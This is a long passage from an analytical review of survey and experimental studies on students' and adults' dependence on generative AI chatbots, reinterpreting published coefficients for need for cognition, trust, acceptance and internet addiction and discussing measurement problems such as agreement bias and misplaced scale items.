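The model includes another route, from pleasant feelings straight to problematic use (β = 0.25), whose size is −0.41 × 0.25, or about −0.10. Pleasant feelings thus account for about −0.16 in all, with or without effort avoidance. The remaining −0.12 or so is unexplained. (The coefficients come from a model that corrects for measurement error and the total is a plain correlation, so the shares are approximate.)

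Kong and colleagues conclude that low need for cognition does not directly lead to over-reliance, but they report no test of a direct link. The published correlations imply that one remains, with a β of about −0.12 after controlling for pleasant feelings and the inclination to avoid effort. Perhaps students who dislike thinking also have less practice working alone, which the survey did not measure.

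The third step also partly reflects how the items are worded. One item on avoiding effort describes turning to AI immediately when a problem is hard, and another begins "I rely on GenAI to complete my work quickly". A student who uses AI compulsively would probably agree with both. Kong and colleagues acknowledge the possible overlap, although they treated the two scales as distinct in their statistical tests.

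The four-week gap makes the survey better than one completed in a single sitting, because a student's mood on one day cannot affect every answer. But the researchers measured each variable only once. The first questionnaire measured need for cognition and pleasant feelings, and the second measured effort avoidance and problematic use, so the only step in the chain that spans the gap is the one from pleasant feelings to effort avoidance. Students who reported pleasant feelings in the first questionnaire may already have been using AI to avoid effort. To show that the feelings increased avoidance, the researchers would have had to measure avoidance in the first questionnaire too and see whether it rose.

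### Academic stress and AI literacy

Kong and colleagues found that the third step of the chain, from effort avoidance to problematic use, was stronger in students under more academic stress and weaker in those with more AI literacy. With stress and literacy in standard deviations from the average, the coefficients amount to:

β for effort avoidance = 0.30 + 0.15 × stress − 0.12 × literacy

Students who want to avoid effort may have little reason to lean on AI when they have few deadlines, but with three essays due in a week they may develop a habit that is hard to control. The coefficient is 0.45 among students one standard deviation above average on stress and 0.15 among those one standard deviation below. For literacy, it is 0.18 among students one standard deviation above average and 0.42 among those one standard deviation below.

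If the influences of stress and literacy add, the coefficient for highly stressed students with low literacy is 0.57. The indirect association of need for cognition through the whole chain is then about −0.11, much weaker than the total association. For students with low stress and high literacy, the indirect association is close to zero.

The claim that AI literacy "neutralizes" the risk goes too far. It rests on a coefficient of 0.18 among highly literate students that was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Yet the smaller coefficient of 0.15 among students with little stress was significant (p = 0.035). The chain was still about 40% as strong in students with high literacy as in those with low literacy.

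The result for literacy also seems to conflict with other surveys. Students who rated their AI literacy higher in Kong and colleagues' survey reported less problematic use (r = −0.25), but in the hallucination experiment by Liu, Jiang and Pang, people who rated their AI skills higher were more dependent. The likely reason is that Kong and colleagues asked about judging AI's output and using it ethically, and had dropped two items on purely technical skill. Technical skill makes a chatbot more useful, whereas people who are good at spotting its mistakes have a reason to rely on it less.

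### A survey with the opposite result

In *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students*, Liu and Hou (2026) expected students with a high need for cognition to find AI more useful, because such students would use it to test and compare ideas. They surveyed 242 university students online between January and April 2026. As their outcome, they measured "problematic reliance" with four items on using AI too much, difficulty limiting it, trouble completing tasks independently, and unease when it is unavailable.

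The results supported the prediction. Need for cognition was associated with perceived usefulness (β = 0.239) after controlling for pleasant feelings and confidence in using AI, and perceived usefulness was associated with problematic reliance (β = 0.288). The product of the two coefficients, 0.069, is about as large as the one for Kong and colleagues' chain but in the opposite direction.

Need for cognition also had a positive plain correlation with problematic reliance (r = 0.301), compared with −0.28 for problematic use in Kong and colleagues' survey. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, since the plausible range is about 0.18 to 0.41 in one survey and −0.36 to −0.19 in the other. Liu and Hou did not include a direct path from need for cognition to reliance. Their correlations imply that, among students who found AI equally useful, a small positive link would remain:

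β for need for cognition = (0.301 − 0.409 × 0.476) / (1 − 0.409²) = 0.13

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the surveys measured different things under the same name. Kong and colleagues used the general 18-item scale, but Liu and Hou used three items adapted from a study of teachers' AI use and reworded for students learning with AI. Liu and Hou warn that these items reflect beliefs and experiences specific to AI, not a general trait. A student who enjoys hard thinking with a chatbot but never reads difficult books could score high. Such a student would find AI useful and might well miss it when it was unavailable.

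A tendency to agree with whatever the questionnaire states may also have contributed. All 28 correlations between Liu and Hou's eight measures are positive, ranging from 0.288 to 0.476. Even academic stress correlates positively with enjoying AI (0.364) and with confidence in using it (0.390), although there is no obvious reason why stressed students would enjoy AI more or feel more confident using it. The researchers removed 15 people who gave the same answer to every item, but that would not catch someone who alternated between "agree" and "strongly agree".

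Liu and Hou also looked for combinations of characteristics that were associated with high problematic reliance. A high need for cognition appeared in three of the four combinations, while academic stress and deep absorption in using AI appeared in all four. The combinations overlap heavily, and each consists of high scores on at least five of the seven characteristics. Students who agreed with most questionnaire statements would produce the same pattern.

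Other evidence is inconclusive. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues, who adapted the LLM-D12 into Turkish, found no association between need for cognition and dependence, and the results of LLM-D12 surveys differ across countries.

### Hours of use

These surveys provide evidence on dependence and problematic use, but not on how often people use chatbots. Kong and colleagues' participants were all at least weekly users, and the published correlations do not include frequency of use. Liu and Hou recorded that 31% of their students used AI almost every day or more, but used this figure only to describe the sample.

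The two surveys also suggest opposite answers about how often people who enjoy thinking use chatbots. Kong and colleagues found that they get less pleasure from AI's shortcuts, which suggests they should use it less. But Liu and Hou found that they consider it more useful, and people who think well of ChatGPT tend to use it more often. Both could be true of different tasks. A programmer who loves algorithms might never ask a chatbot to design one but use it all day for documentation. Need for cognition would then affect what the programmer asks for but have little effect on total hours.

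### Handing over the thinking

Studies of what people ask chatbots to do test more directly whether people use them to avoid effort. In *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* (2026), Chang surveyed 1,123 Chinese students about three kinds of cognitive offloading. Memory offloading means letting AI store and retrieve information. Assistive offloading covers drafts, summaries and complete answers to hard problems, and thinking offloading covers judgements and decisions.

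Students with a higher need for cognition reported less assistive offloading, as the first prediction implies. Need for cognition was not significantly linked to memory or thinking offloading. With 1,123 students, a correlation of only about 0.06 would have been significant, so any link to these two in the sample was very weak.

People who enjoy thinking are no less likely to let AI make their decisions, perhaps partly because few decisions are interesting problems. Someone could love crosswords and still ask a chatbot what to have for lunch. The thinking items also partly measure trust, since one of them is that AI's suggestions and answers are generally "scientific and trustworthy".

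Maier and colleagues recorded participants' chatbot use instead of asking them about it. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised fractions and then took a test without help. During practice, 558 of them could consult a chatbot that gave hints by default and a complete answer only on request. The researchers counted the requests for complete answers on nine practice problems.

Each additional point on the five-point need for cognition scale was associated with about half the odds of requesting a complete answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.52, with a plausible range from 0.33 to 0.82). For example, if one person requests the answer to 20% of problems, a comparable person who scores one point higher would request it for about 12%. General trust in AI did not significantly predict these requests.

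The researchers had not committed to testing this relationship in advance, and it may partly reflect skill. Someone who enjoys hard problems is probably better at fractions and has less reason to ask for answers. People who were confident of solving the problems without AI were much less likely to request answers (odds ratio 0.32). Maier and colleagues analysed need for cognition and confidence separately, so the figure of 0.52 for need for cognition is not adjusted for confidence. Even so, the experiment supports the first prediction better than a questionnaire can, because a general tendency to agree with statements does not lead people to request more answers.

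Need for cognition may also affect how easily people change their minds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants completed a scale of susceptibility to persuasion. Of the scale's components, low need for cognition was most clearly linked to being persuaded. However, being persuaded is overreliance only when the assistant is wrong, and people who enjoy thinking may also be slow to accept correct answers.

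### Making people think first

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance on AI with cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and enforced delays, which are meant to make people think before they accept its advice. These measures might help people with a low need for cognition most, since they are less likely to think hard unprompted, or least, since a person can sit through a delay without thinking.

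Buçinca and colleagues ran an experiment with 199 people before ChatGPT was released. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the comparison conditions, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing conditions, they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

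The researchers divided the participants at the median score on four need for cognition items. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, the two halves responded as follows:

| Response to wrong advice | High half, explanation only | High half, forcing | Low half, explanation only | Low half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
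| Made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, and warn that it could widen the gap between the groups. They base this on a drop in following wrong advice that was significant in the high half but not in the low half. However, they tested each half separately and did not report a test of the difference between them. The share choosing the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points in the high half and 17 in the low half. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be chance.

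The halves differed more when success meant giving the best complete answer, with both the right ingredient and the best substitute. By this measure, success after wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half. This difference, too, could be due to chance.

The table also shows that, with explanations alone, people with a high need for cognition followed wrong advice more often than people with a low one. This does not fit the idea that people with a high need for cognition scrutinise everything, but the low half may have followed the AI less because they made more mistakes of their own.

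Later studies have used chatbots and larger samples. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept its draft. One group first identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. Identifying assumptions alone reduced overreliance most. Traits such as people's disposition to think influenced whether they revised their judgement of the AI's response, but overreliance depended mainly on the design of the review task.

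Maier and colleagues tested whether the benefit of feedback on chatbot use depended on need for cognition. After each practice problem, some participants read a short description of how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. This feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved test results. The benefit did not differ significantly with need for cognition, but the estimate was imprecise. Each additional point of need for cognition could plausibly make the feedback much more or much less effective at reducing requests for complete answers. The experiment therefore does not rule out the inequality that worried Buçinca and colleagues.

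*Graphionale* (2026) found in an experiment that presenting an AI's reasoning as a graph, compared with the other format, reduced overtrust more among people with a higher need for cognition, but also increased their undertrust more. The effects of graphs on appropriate trust and on correcting the AI's errors did not differ with need for cognition. People who enjoy thinking may therefore have become more sceptical of the AI in general without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In verbal reasoning, where graphs reduced their overtrust, these people also rated the graphs as less usable and less helpful.

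## The four characteristics measured in the same people

Most of the surveys described so far measured only one or two of the four characteristics. But the characteristics overlap. People who accept AI tend to trust chatbots, so an apparent link between trust and dependence may really be a link between acceptance and dependence. To separate the characteristics, researchers need to measure all four in the same people. Yankouskaya and colleagues did this when they tested the LLM-D12, their questionnaire on instrumental and relationship dependence. Researchers who translated it into Arabic, Spanish, Turkish and German have since repeated the analysis.

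### The British survey

Yankouskaya and colleagues recruited 646 people through Prolific between late March and mid-April 2025. All were adults who lived in the United Kingdom and identified as British. After the researchers excluded non-users and people who did not finish or failed attention checks, 526 remained, with an average age of 28. Besides the LLM-D12, they completed five other measures:

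| Measure | Possible range | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness of the model | 0 to 80 | 57.40 | 13.63 |
| Acceptance of AI | 0 to 20 | 12.29 | 3.63 |
| Fear of AI | 0 to 30 | 13.21 | 5.99 |
| Need for cognition | 6 to 30 | 20.62 | 5.03 |
| Internet addiction | 7 to 35 | 19.27 | 5.85 |

The acceptance and fear scores come from the ATAI. The trust scale has one item for each of eight qualities: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues took these qualities from TrustLLM, a framework for testing models, and turned each into a question about what users believe. They wanted to measure judgements about a model separately from the willingness to rely on it.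 The wording doesn't fully separate the two, since the item on truthfulness begins "I trust my primary LLM will provide".

On the internet addiction scale, people report, for example, how often they neglect household chores to spend more time online. The researchers included the scale because they expected people who have trouble limiting their internet use to depend more on language models too.

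They then predicted each kind of dependence from all five measures at once. Together, the measures explained 36% of the variance in instrumental dependence and 20% in relationship dependence. Acceptance, perceived trustworthiness and internet addiction each predicted both kinds when the other measures were held constant. Fear did not significantly predict either (p = 0.485 and 0.470). Need for cognition narrowly missed significance for instrumental dependence (p = 0.054) and was not significant for relationship dependence (p = 0.141).

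Explaining 36% of the variance is substantial because dependence scores fluctuate from week to week. When Coşkun Aslan and colleagues gave the Turkish version to 55 people twice, a week apart, the instrumental scores from the two occasions correlated at 0.70. If British scores are about as stable, roughly 30% of their variance is fluctuation that no lasting characteristic could predict, and the five measures would account for about half of the rest.

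### Converting the printed coefficients

It is harder to tell which of the five measures matters most. Yankouskaya and colleagues report a β for each, and acceptance has the largest for both instrumental dependence (0.37) and relationship dependence (0.57). The values for trust are 0.18 and 0.11. If these are standardised coefficients, they suggest that acceptance matters far more than trust, especially among people who treat a model as a companion.

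However, the figures are almost certainly in raw points, like the coefficients for frequency of use above. A standardised coefficient of 0.57 would by itself add 0.57², or 32%, to the explained variance, but the whole model explained only 20%. The other predictors could lower the total that much only if people who accept AI more were much less prone to internet addiction or trusted their model much less, which is implausible. The result for need for cognition also suggests raw points, because in a sample of 526 a standardised coefficient of −0.09 for instrumental dependence would have a p-value of about 0.01, not 0.054.

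Raw coefficients depend on the length of each scale. One point is a big step on the acceptance scale, which runs from 0 to 20, but a small one on the trust scale, which runs from 0 to 80. To compare them, we need to convert each raw coefficient, b, into standard deviations:

β = b × SD of the predictor / SD of the outcome

The table above gives the predictors' standard deviations. Those of the two dependence scores can be estimated from their items. For a scale with k items,

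variance of the total = sum of the item variances / (1 − α × (k − 1) / k)

The variances of the six instrumental items add up to 12.1, and alpha is 0.84, so the variance of the total is 12.1 / 0.30, or about 40. Its standard deviation is therefore about 6.4 points. The same calculation for relationship dependence, with a sum of 13.9 and an alpha of 0.91, gives about 7.6 points. The coefficient of trust for instrumental dependence then becomes

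β = 0.18 × 13.63 / 6.4 = 0.38

The Spanish translation provides an outside check. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, gave the same five measures to 386 people living in Spain and published coefficients that are explicitly standardised. The table compares them with the British figures:

| Predictor | Instrumental: UK printed | Instrumental: UK converted | Instrumental: Spain | Relationship: UK printed | Relationship: UK converted | Relationship: Spain |
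|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Internet addiction | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Acceptance of AI | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Need for cognition | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Fear of AI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

After conversion, trust is the strongest predictor of instrumental dependence and acceptance is the weakest of the three that matter, the reverse of the printed order. The Spanish results for instrumental dependence follow the converted order. Yankouskaya and colleagues also use this order in their discussion, where they list the strongest associations as trust, internet addiction and positive attitudes, in that order. They also ran a relative-importance analysis, which divides the explained variance among overlapping predictors. Without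 the weights from that analysis, the order in their discussion is only a rough check.

The converted coefficients also fit the explained variance. If trust and acceptance correlate at about 0.5 and the other predictors are roughly unrelated, the three main coefficients for relationship dependence imply

R² = 0.20² + 0.16² + 0.27² + 2 × 0.20 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.19

The reported figure is 0.20, whereas the printed coefficients would give 0.44. For instrumental dependence, the reported figure is 0.36, and the converted coefficients give 0.35 and the printed ones 0.33, which is too close to distinguish the two sets. The conversions are estimates because they rely on rounded coefficients and on standard deviations calculated from the items.

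The printed figures make acceptance look much more important for relationship dependence than for instrumental dependence, but the converted figures differ little (0.27 and 0.21). Yankouskaya and colleagues compared the plain correlations and found no significant difference for acceptance either (p = 0.25). Trust did correlate more strongly with instrumental dependence than with relationship dependence (p = 0.0002). People presumably need to believe a model's answers to hand it decisions, but may not care much about its accuracy when they talk to it for company.

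### Results in five languages

*Measuring Large Language Models Dependency* (Alshakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the Arabic version, and *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model dependency scale* (Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the German version. The table shows which kind of dependence each characteristic significantly predicted. All the significant links for need for cognition were negative.

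| Sample | People | Acceptance of AI | Perceived trustworthiness | Internet addiction | Need for cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 526 | Both | Both | Both | Neither |
| Arabic speakers | 250 | Instrumental | Relationship | Instrumental | Relationship |
| Spain | 386 | Both | Both | Both | Neither |
| Türkiye | 387 | Yes (joint test) | Yes (joint test) | Yes (joint test) | No (joint test) |
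| German speakers | 402 | Both | Both | Both | Relationship |

Coşkun Aslan and colleagues tested each characteristic against both kinds of dependence at once, so their results do not show which kind it predicted.

Acceptance and trust were each associated with at least one kind of dependence in every sample. This is better evidence than a single survey, but the five studies are not fully independent. Yankouskaya and Ali co-wrote all of them, and they use the same questionnaire. The 250 Arabic speakers are also probably the same people as the Arab sample in Rizvi and colleagues.

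The Arabic results look like an exception, since in that small sample acceptance was associated only with instrumental dependence and trust only with relationship dependence. But if the true coefficient of acceptance for relationship dependence were 0.13, as in Spain, it would be significant in only about four in ten studies of 250 people. Differences between "both" and "instrumental" in the table may therefore reflect sample size more than culture.

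In *Workaholism is associated with dependency on Large Language Models*, a study of 1,490 people in China, Germany and the United Kingdom, the dependence items were related to the two scores in much the same way in all three countries. This property, called metric invariance, supports comparing associations across countries but not average scores, because people in one country may give lower ratings for the same degree of dependence. British respondents averaged about 21 out of 36 on instrumental dependence, compared with 16 in Spain and 14 in Türkiye. The gap between Britain and Spain, about 0.8 of a British standard deviation, could come from translation, different habits in using rating scales or real differences in dependence.

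These averages also show that high dependence is uncommon. British participants' average answer to an instrumental item was halfway between "somewhat disagree" and "somewhat agree", and their average answer to a relationship item was closer to "disagree". A characteristic that "predicts dependence" in these studies therefore mostly distinguishes people who firmly reject the statements from people who half accept them.

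The results for fear conflict. In Spain, people who feared AI more were slightly more instrumentally dependent (β = 0.10). Tran and colleagues describe this link as falling short of significance, although their table gives p = 0.037. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues found a significant link with fear in Türkiye (p < 0.001), but their joint test cannot show whether fearful people were more or less dependent. In Britain, fear and dependence had weak negative correlations, which disappeared after adjustment.

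The Spanish result compares people with equal acceptance and trust. This adjustment matters because fearful people generally accept AI less, which lowers their dependence. The result resembles the one from Frenkenberg and Hochman's survey, in which anxiety was linked to dependence only in comparisons of people with equal motives for using AI. However, the Spanish coefficient is small, and there was no similar link in the larger British survey.

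### The trust item in the acceptance score

One of the two ATAI acceptance items is about trusting AI, so the analyses above include trust twice, once for AI in general and once for a particular model. The link between acceptance and dependence could come from the trust item or from the other item, which is about AI benefiting humankind.

The two items are related but far from interchangeable. With only two items, the formula for alpha given earlier can be rearranged to find the correlation between them:

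r = α / (2 − α) = 0.687 / (2 − 0.687) = 0.52

They therefore share just over a quarter of their variance. It is quite possible that one of them predicts dependence and the other does not.

In the Spanish study, acceptance and trust appear to overlap considerably. If the five predictors of instrumental dependence were unrelated, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.044, but the standard errors are 0.059 for acceptance and 0.056 for trust. These figures imply that the other four predictors explain about 44% of the variance in acceptance and 38% of the variance in trust. Most of this shared variance is probably common to acceptance and trust. Internet addiction and need for cognition overlap little with the other predictors.

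This overlap makes it hard to separate the contributions of acceptance and trust. The coefficient for acceptance compares people who trust their own model equally, which removes much of what acceptance normally involves. Which coefficient is larger could easily change from one sample to another. For relationship dependence, acceptance has the larger coefficient in Britain and trust has the larger one in Spain. The sum of the two is more reliable. A British user one standard deviation above another on both would be expected to score 0.38 + 0.21 = 0.59 standard deviations higher on instrumental dependence, or nearly 4 points. The Spanish coefficients give 0.47 standard deviations.

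Yankouskaya and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with the benefit item alone. If its coefficient were close to zero, acceptance of AI would add little to what trust already predicts. If it remained around 0.2, general approval of AI would predict dependence even among people who trust their chatbot equally.

### Need for cognition

Researchers have explained the results for need for cognition in several incompatible ways. In Britain, the link came closer to significance for instrumental dependence than for relationship dependence. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy thinking less give more of their mental work to the models, while relationship dependence arises from social and emotional needs. But the German and Arabic studies found a significant link only for relationship dependence. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues, who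 found no link, conclude that people who enjoy thinking may be just as prone to dependence because they use models for complex work.

The British figures do not support a difference between the two kinds of dependence. The raw coefficient is −0.09 for both, and the converted ones are −0.07 and −0.06. The p-values differ mainly because the predictors leave more variation in relationship dependence scores unexplained, which makes that estimate less precise. A direct comparison of the plain correlations also found no significant difference (p = 0.39).

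A simpler explanation is that need for cognition has a small negative link with both kinds of dependence, and chance determines where it reaches significance. If the true coefficient were always −0.06, a study of 400 people would find it significant less than a quarter of the time. Several studies of that size would produce a mix of significant and non-significant results much like the one in the table.

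The absence of a link in Türkiye is weak evidence that need for cognition does not matter, because unreliable measurement makes associations look smaller. The six-item scale had an alpha of only 0.62 there, compared with 0.86 in Britain and 0.87 in Spain. Measurement error of this size would reduce a correlation to about 79% of its true value, compared with 93% in Britain, so it could hide a small link but not a large one.

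The British and Spanish surveys rule out a strong link in people like their respondents. The plausible range for instrumental dependence is about −0.14 to 0 in Britain and −0.13 to 0.05 in Spain. By contrast, the correlation was −0.28 in Kong and colleagues' survey and 0.30 in Liu and Hou's. Part of the gap may arise because these two are plain correlations, while the LLM-D12 figures from Britain and Spain are adjusted. The outcomes also differ. Kong and colleagues asked about difficulty in stopping, whereas a person can score fairly high on instrumental dependence by usually turning to a model for help with decisions.

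### Internet addiction as a rival predictor

Internet addiction predicted dependence about as well as the attitudes did, and in the Turkish joint test it was the strongest of the five predictors (F = 19.39, compared with 10.63 for acceptance and 9.43 for trust). Dependence on language models may therefore have less to do with AI than with a general difficulty in limiting time online.

Internet addiction cannot be the whole explanation, because acceptance and trust still predicted dependence among people with equal internet addiction scores. Internet addiction also remained a significant predictor when acceptance and trust were held constant. The two explanations seem to add to each other, so a user who trusts the model and also struggles to log off is likely to be more dependent than someone with only one of these characteristics.

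Adjusting for internet addiction is complicated, however, because using a chatbot is also time spent online. A person who neglects chores to talk to a chatbot would also report neglecting them to spend time online. Part of the internet addiction score may therefore measure chatbot dependence. Holding the score constant would then remove some of the dependence that the researchers want to explain, and the coefficients for trust and acceptance would be too low.

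Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that dependence on language models is not simply a form of internet addiction. One of their reasons is that items resembling addiction symptoms, such as one about spending exactly the time needed, performed poorly and were removed. But that item was reverse-worded, so agreement meant less dependence. All seven items that failed the first quality check were reverse-worded, and respondents may have had trouble with the wording rather than the subject.

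In Britain, internet addiction was more closely linked to instrumental than to relationship dependence (p = 0.006), while in Spain the two correlations were almost identical (0.25 and 0.27). The British result is surprising, since attachment to a virtual companion seems more like an addiction than asking for help with decisions does. But one instrumental item, about not noticing how much time one spends with the model, is close to what internet addiction scales measure, and none of the relationship items is.

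### A sample of frequent users

The British respondents averaged 8.49 out of 10 for frequency of use, with a standard deviation of 1.38. A rating of 5 is about two and a half standard deviations below that average, so probably only a handful of the 526 were occasional users.

So narrow a range tends to weaken correlations. The raw coefficient of 1.36 that links frequency to instrumental dependence converts to a β of 0.30. Suppose that frequency had a standard deviation of 3 among everyone who has ever tried a chatbot, and that the relationship were otherwise the same (3 is an invented figure). The standard deviation of dependence would rise to about 7.3, and

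β = 1.36 × 3 / 7.3 = 0.56

The relationship may differ among light users, though. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a year can hardly depend on it, however much they trust it, so trust could be almost unrelated to dependence in this group. The survey cannot show whether it is. It also leaves out people who distrust chatbots so much that they never use them, so it cannot show whether distrust keeps people from becoming dependent.

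The Spanish and Turkish samples were selected partly on dependence. In Spain, people could take part if they used their model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on it, so someone who used a model once a week qualified only if they felt dependent. The light users in the sample were probably much more dependent than light users in general, which makes frequency of use look less important than it is.

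Relationship dependence also varied with how people used their model, but not consistently across countries. British people who both typed and spoke to it scored 5.23 points higher than those who only typed, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. In Spain the difference was only 0.86 points and not significant (p = 0.36). Both samples included few voice users, 67 in Britain and 50 in Spain. Liebherr and colleagues also found that people who combined several modes of interaction were more dependent.

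The result for phones was more consistent. People who mainly used their model on a phone scored higher on relationship dependence than those who used a computer, by 2.21 points in Britain and 2.46 in Spain. (The Spanish paper's table of averages shows the reverse, but the two figures appear to be swapped. The overall average of 13.0 is possible only if phone users averaged 14.8 and computer users 12.1.)

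In both countries, the researchers analysed patterns of use separately from attitudes, so their results do not show whether a trusting user is more dependent than a sceptical one who opens the chatbot just as often. If trust goes with dependence mainly because trusting people use chatbots more, adding frequency of use to the model would shrink the coefficient for trust.

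## What the questionnaires can and cannot show

The surveys built around the LLM-D12 compare people's answers to one set of questions with their answers to another. Some of the correlation may come from the questions or from how people answer them, rather than from a real link between attitudes and dependence. Poor measurement can also hide a link that exists.

### Items that measure something else

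If a dependence scale includes items about trust or anxiety, its correlation with a trust or anxiety questionnaire is partly a correlation of a thing with itself. When Dagnino and colleagues regrouped the studies in their scoping review by what the items measured, many did not match their stated subject:

| Subject of the study | Items on that subject | Items on another kind of problematic use | Mixed or unclear items |
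|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Cognitive overreliance | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 | 4 | 1 |

One study of compulsive use appears in two columns because it measured both kinds. Four of the six studies of emotional dependence used items about compulsive use, so a finding about "emotional dependence" may be weak evidence about people's feelings for a chatbot.

One of the mixed scales includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The programmer would agree only with the last item, and preferring a tool is not a problem in itself. A lonely user might agree only with the second, yet both would get the same number of points.

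A few misplaced items can have a large effect. Suppose that dependence on AI and anxiety about it are completely unrelated, but that two of the five items on a dependence scale really measure anxiety. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.6, and each of the two anxiety items correlates at 0.7 with a separate anxiety questionnaire. (These numbers are invented.) If every item has a variance of 1, the variance of the dependence total is

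(3 + 6 × 0.6) + (2 + 2 × 0.6) = 9.8

and its correlation with the anxiety questionnaire is

r = (0.7 + 0.7) / √9.8 = 0.45

A single misplaced item would produce a correlation of 0.20. The correlation was 0.71 in the Peruvian survey by Morales-García and colleagues, whose dependence scale contains items close to AI anxiety. On these assumptions, two misplaced items would explain much, but not all, of that figure. Researchers could test this by recalculating the correlation without the suspect items.

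The LLM-D12 has less of this problem, because none of its items asks whether the model is accurate or whether the user fears AI.

### The tendency to agree

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a statement says, may have raised the correlations in Morales-García and colleagues' survey. It is one form of common-method bias, in which associations are false or inflated because the same people answered all the questions in the same way. Researchers usually guard against agreement bias with reverse-worded items, like those in the need for cognition scale.

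Eight of the LLM-D12's original items were reverse-worded, including all seven that failed the first quality check. In this check, Yankouskaya and colleagues tested whether people with higher total scores also tended to give higher answers to each item. The seven items had scalability coefficients, which measure how well an item fits with the others, of 0.05 to 0.18, compared with 0.23 to 0.39 for the 18 ordinary items. The only reverse-worded item in the final scale is "I use it solely as a tool", followed by a clause about not expressing feelings.

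Someone who strongly agrees with every statement scores 36 out of 36 on instrumental dependence, 31 out of 36 on relationship dependence, and the maximum on acceptance of AI and perceived trustworthiness. If many respondents tended to agree with statements whatever they said, a survey would find acceptance, trust and dependence correlated even if they were unrelated.

Researchers routinely drop items that fit badly, but agreement bias makes reverse-worded items fit badly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that real dependence accounts for 35% of the variance in answers to an item, the tendency to agree for 15%, and chance for 50%. Two ordinary items then correlate at 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. An ordinary item and a reverse-worded one correlate at only 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, because the tendency to agree pushes their scores in opposite directions, so the reverse-worded items look faulty. Without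 them, six ordinary items have an alpha of 0.86, close to the 0.84 that Yankouskaya and colleagues report for instrumental dependence.

Now suppose that a six-item trust scale has the same make-up and that trust has nothing to do with dependence. Averaging six items removes most of the chance variation but none of the tendency to agree, so the two scales correlate at

r = 0.15 / (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 / 6) = 0.26

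If half the items in either scale were reverse-worded, the tendency to agree would cancel out and the correlation would be zero.

The seven items may have failed for other reasons, such as awkward wording. After a pilot test with 27 people, the researchers reworded a statement about spending more time than planned as "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding". The new item covers both time and conversations, and a hurried reader could easily misunderstand it.

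The results for fear of AI also suggest that agreement bias was not very strong in the British survey. People who agree with everything would score high on both fear and dependence, which would push the correlation between the two upwards. The correlation was slightly negative, at about −0.09 for relationship dependence. With the shares assumed above, the real correlation would have to be nearly −0.6 to produce that figure, which seems too strong. Agreement bias is a more likely explanation for the uniformly positive correlations in Liu and Hou's survey.

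### Why the single-factor test is weak

Many researchers check for common-method bias with Harman's single-factor test. They fit a model in which a single factor accounts for all the correlations between the measures, and if it fits badly, they conclude that the bias is not severe. Yankouskaya and colleagues found a poor fit (a comparative fit index of 0.76, below the 0.90 they treated as acceptable).

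The test can detect only a bias strong enough to outweigh almost everything else. In the invented example, the tendency to agree produced the whole correlation between trust and dependence. But items within each scale correlated at 0.50, and items from different scales at only 0.15. A one-factor model cannot reproduce both figures, so it would fit badly and the data would pass the test.

The British version of the test was also coarse, because it presumably used total scores rather than answers to individual items. The researchers report 14 degrees of freedom, and a one-factor model of k measures has k × (k − 3) / 2, so theirs had seven measures. These are presumably the two dependence scores and the five other totals.

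Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not exhaustive and name some alternatives. One is a marker variable, a question that has nothing to do with the subject, such as how much people like gardening. If liking gardening correlates at 0.10 with dependence, a researcher can treat 0.10 as an estimate of the bias and adjust the other correlations. An observed 0.40 becomes

(0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33

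The researchers decided against adding an unrelated variable to the model because there was no established one and it would make the model more complex. They also could not spread the questionnaires over time, since each person took part in a single session. But even a four-week gap, as in Kong and colleagues' survey, does little to reduce agreement bias, because people who habitually agree with statements will probably still do so a month later.

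### Unreliable scales

Shared items and agreement bias usually inflate correlations, whereas random error shrinks them. People misread a question, hesitate between two answers or feel different on the day, and these accidents blur any real link. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without them:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

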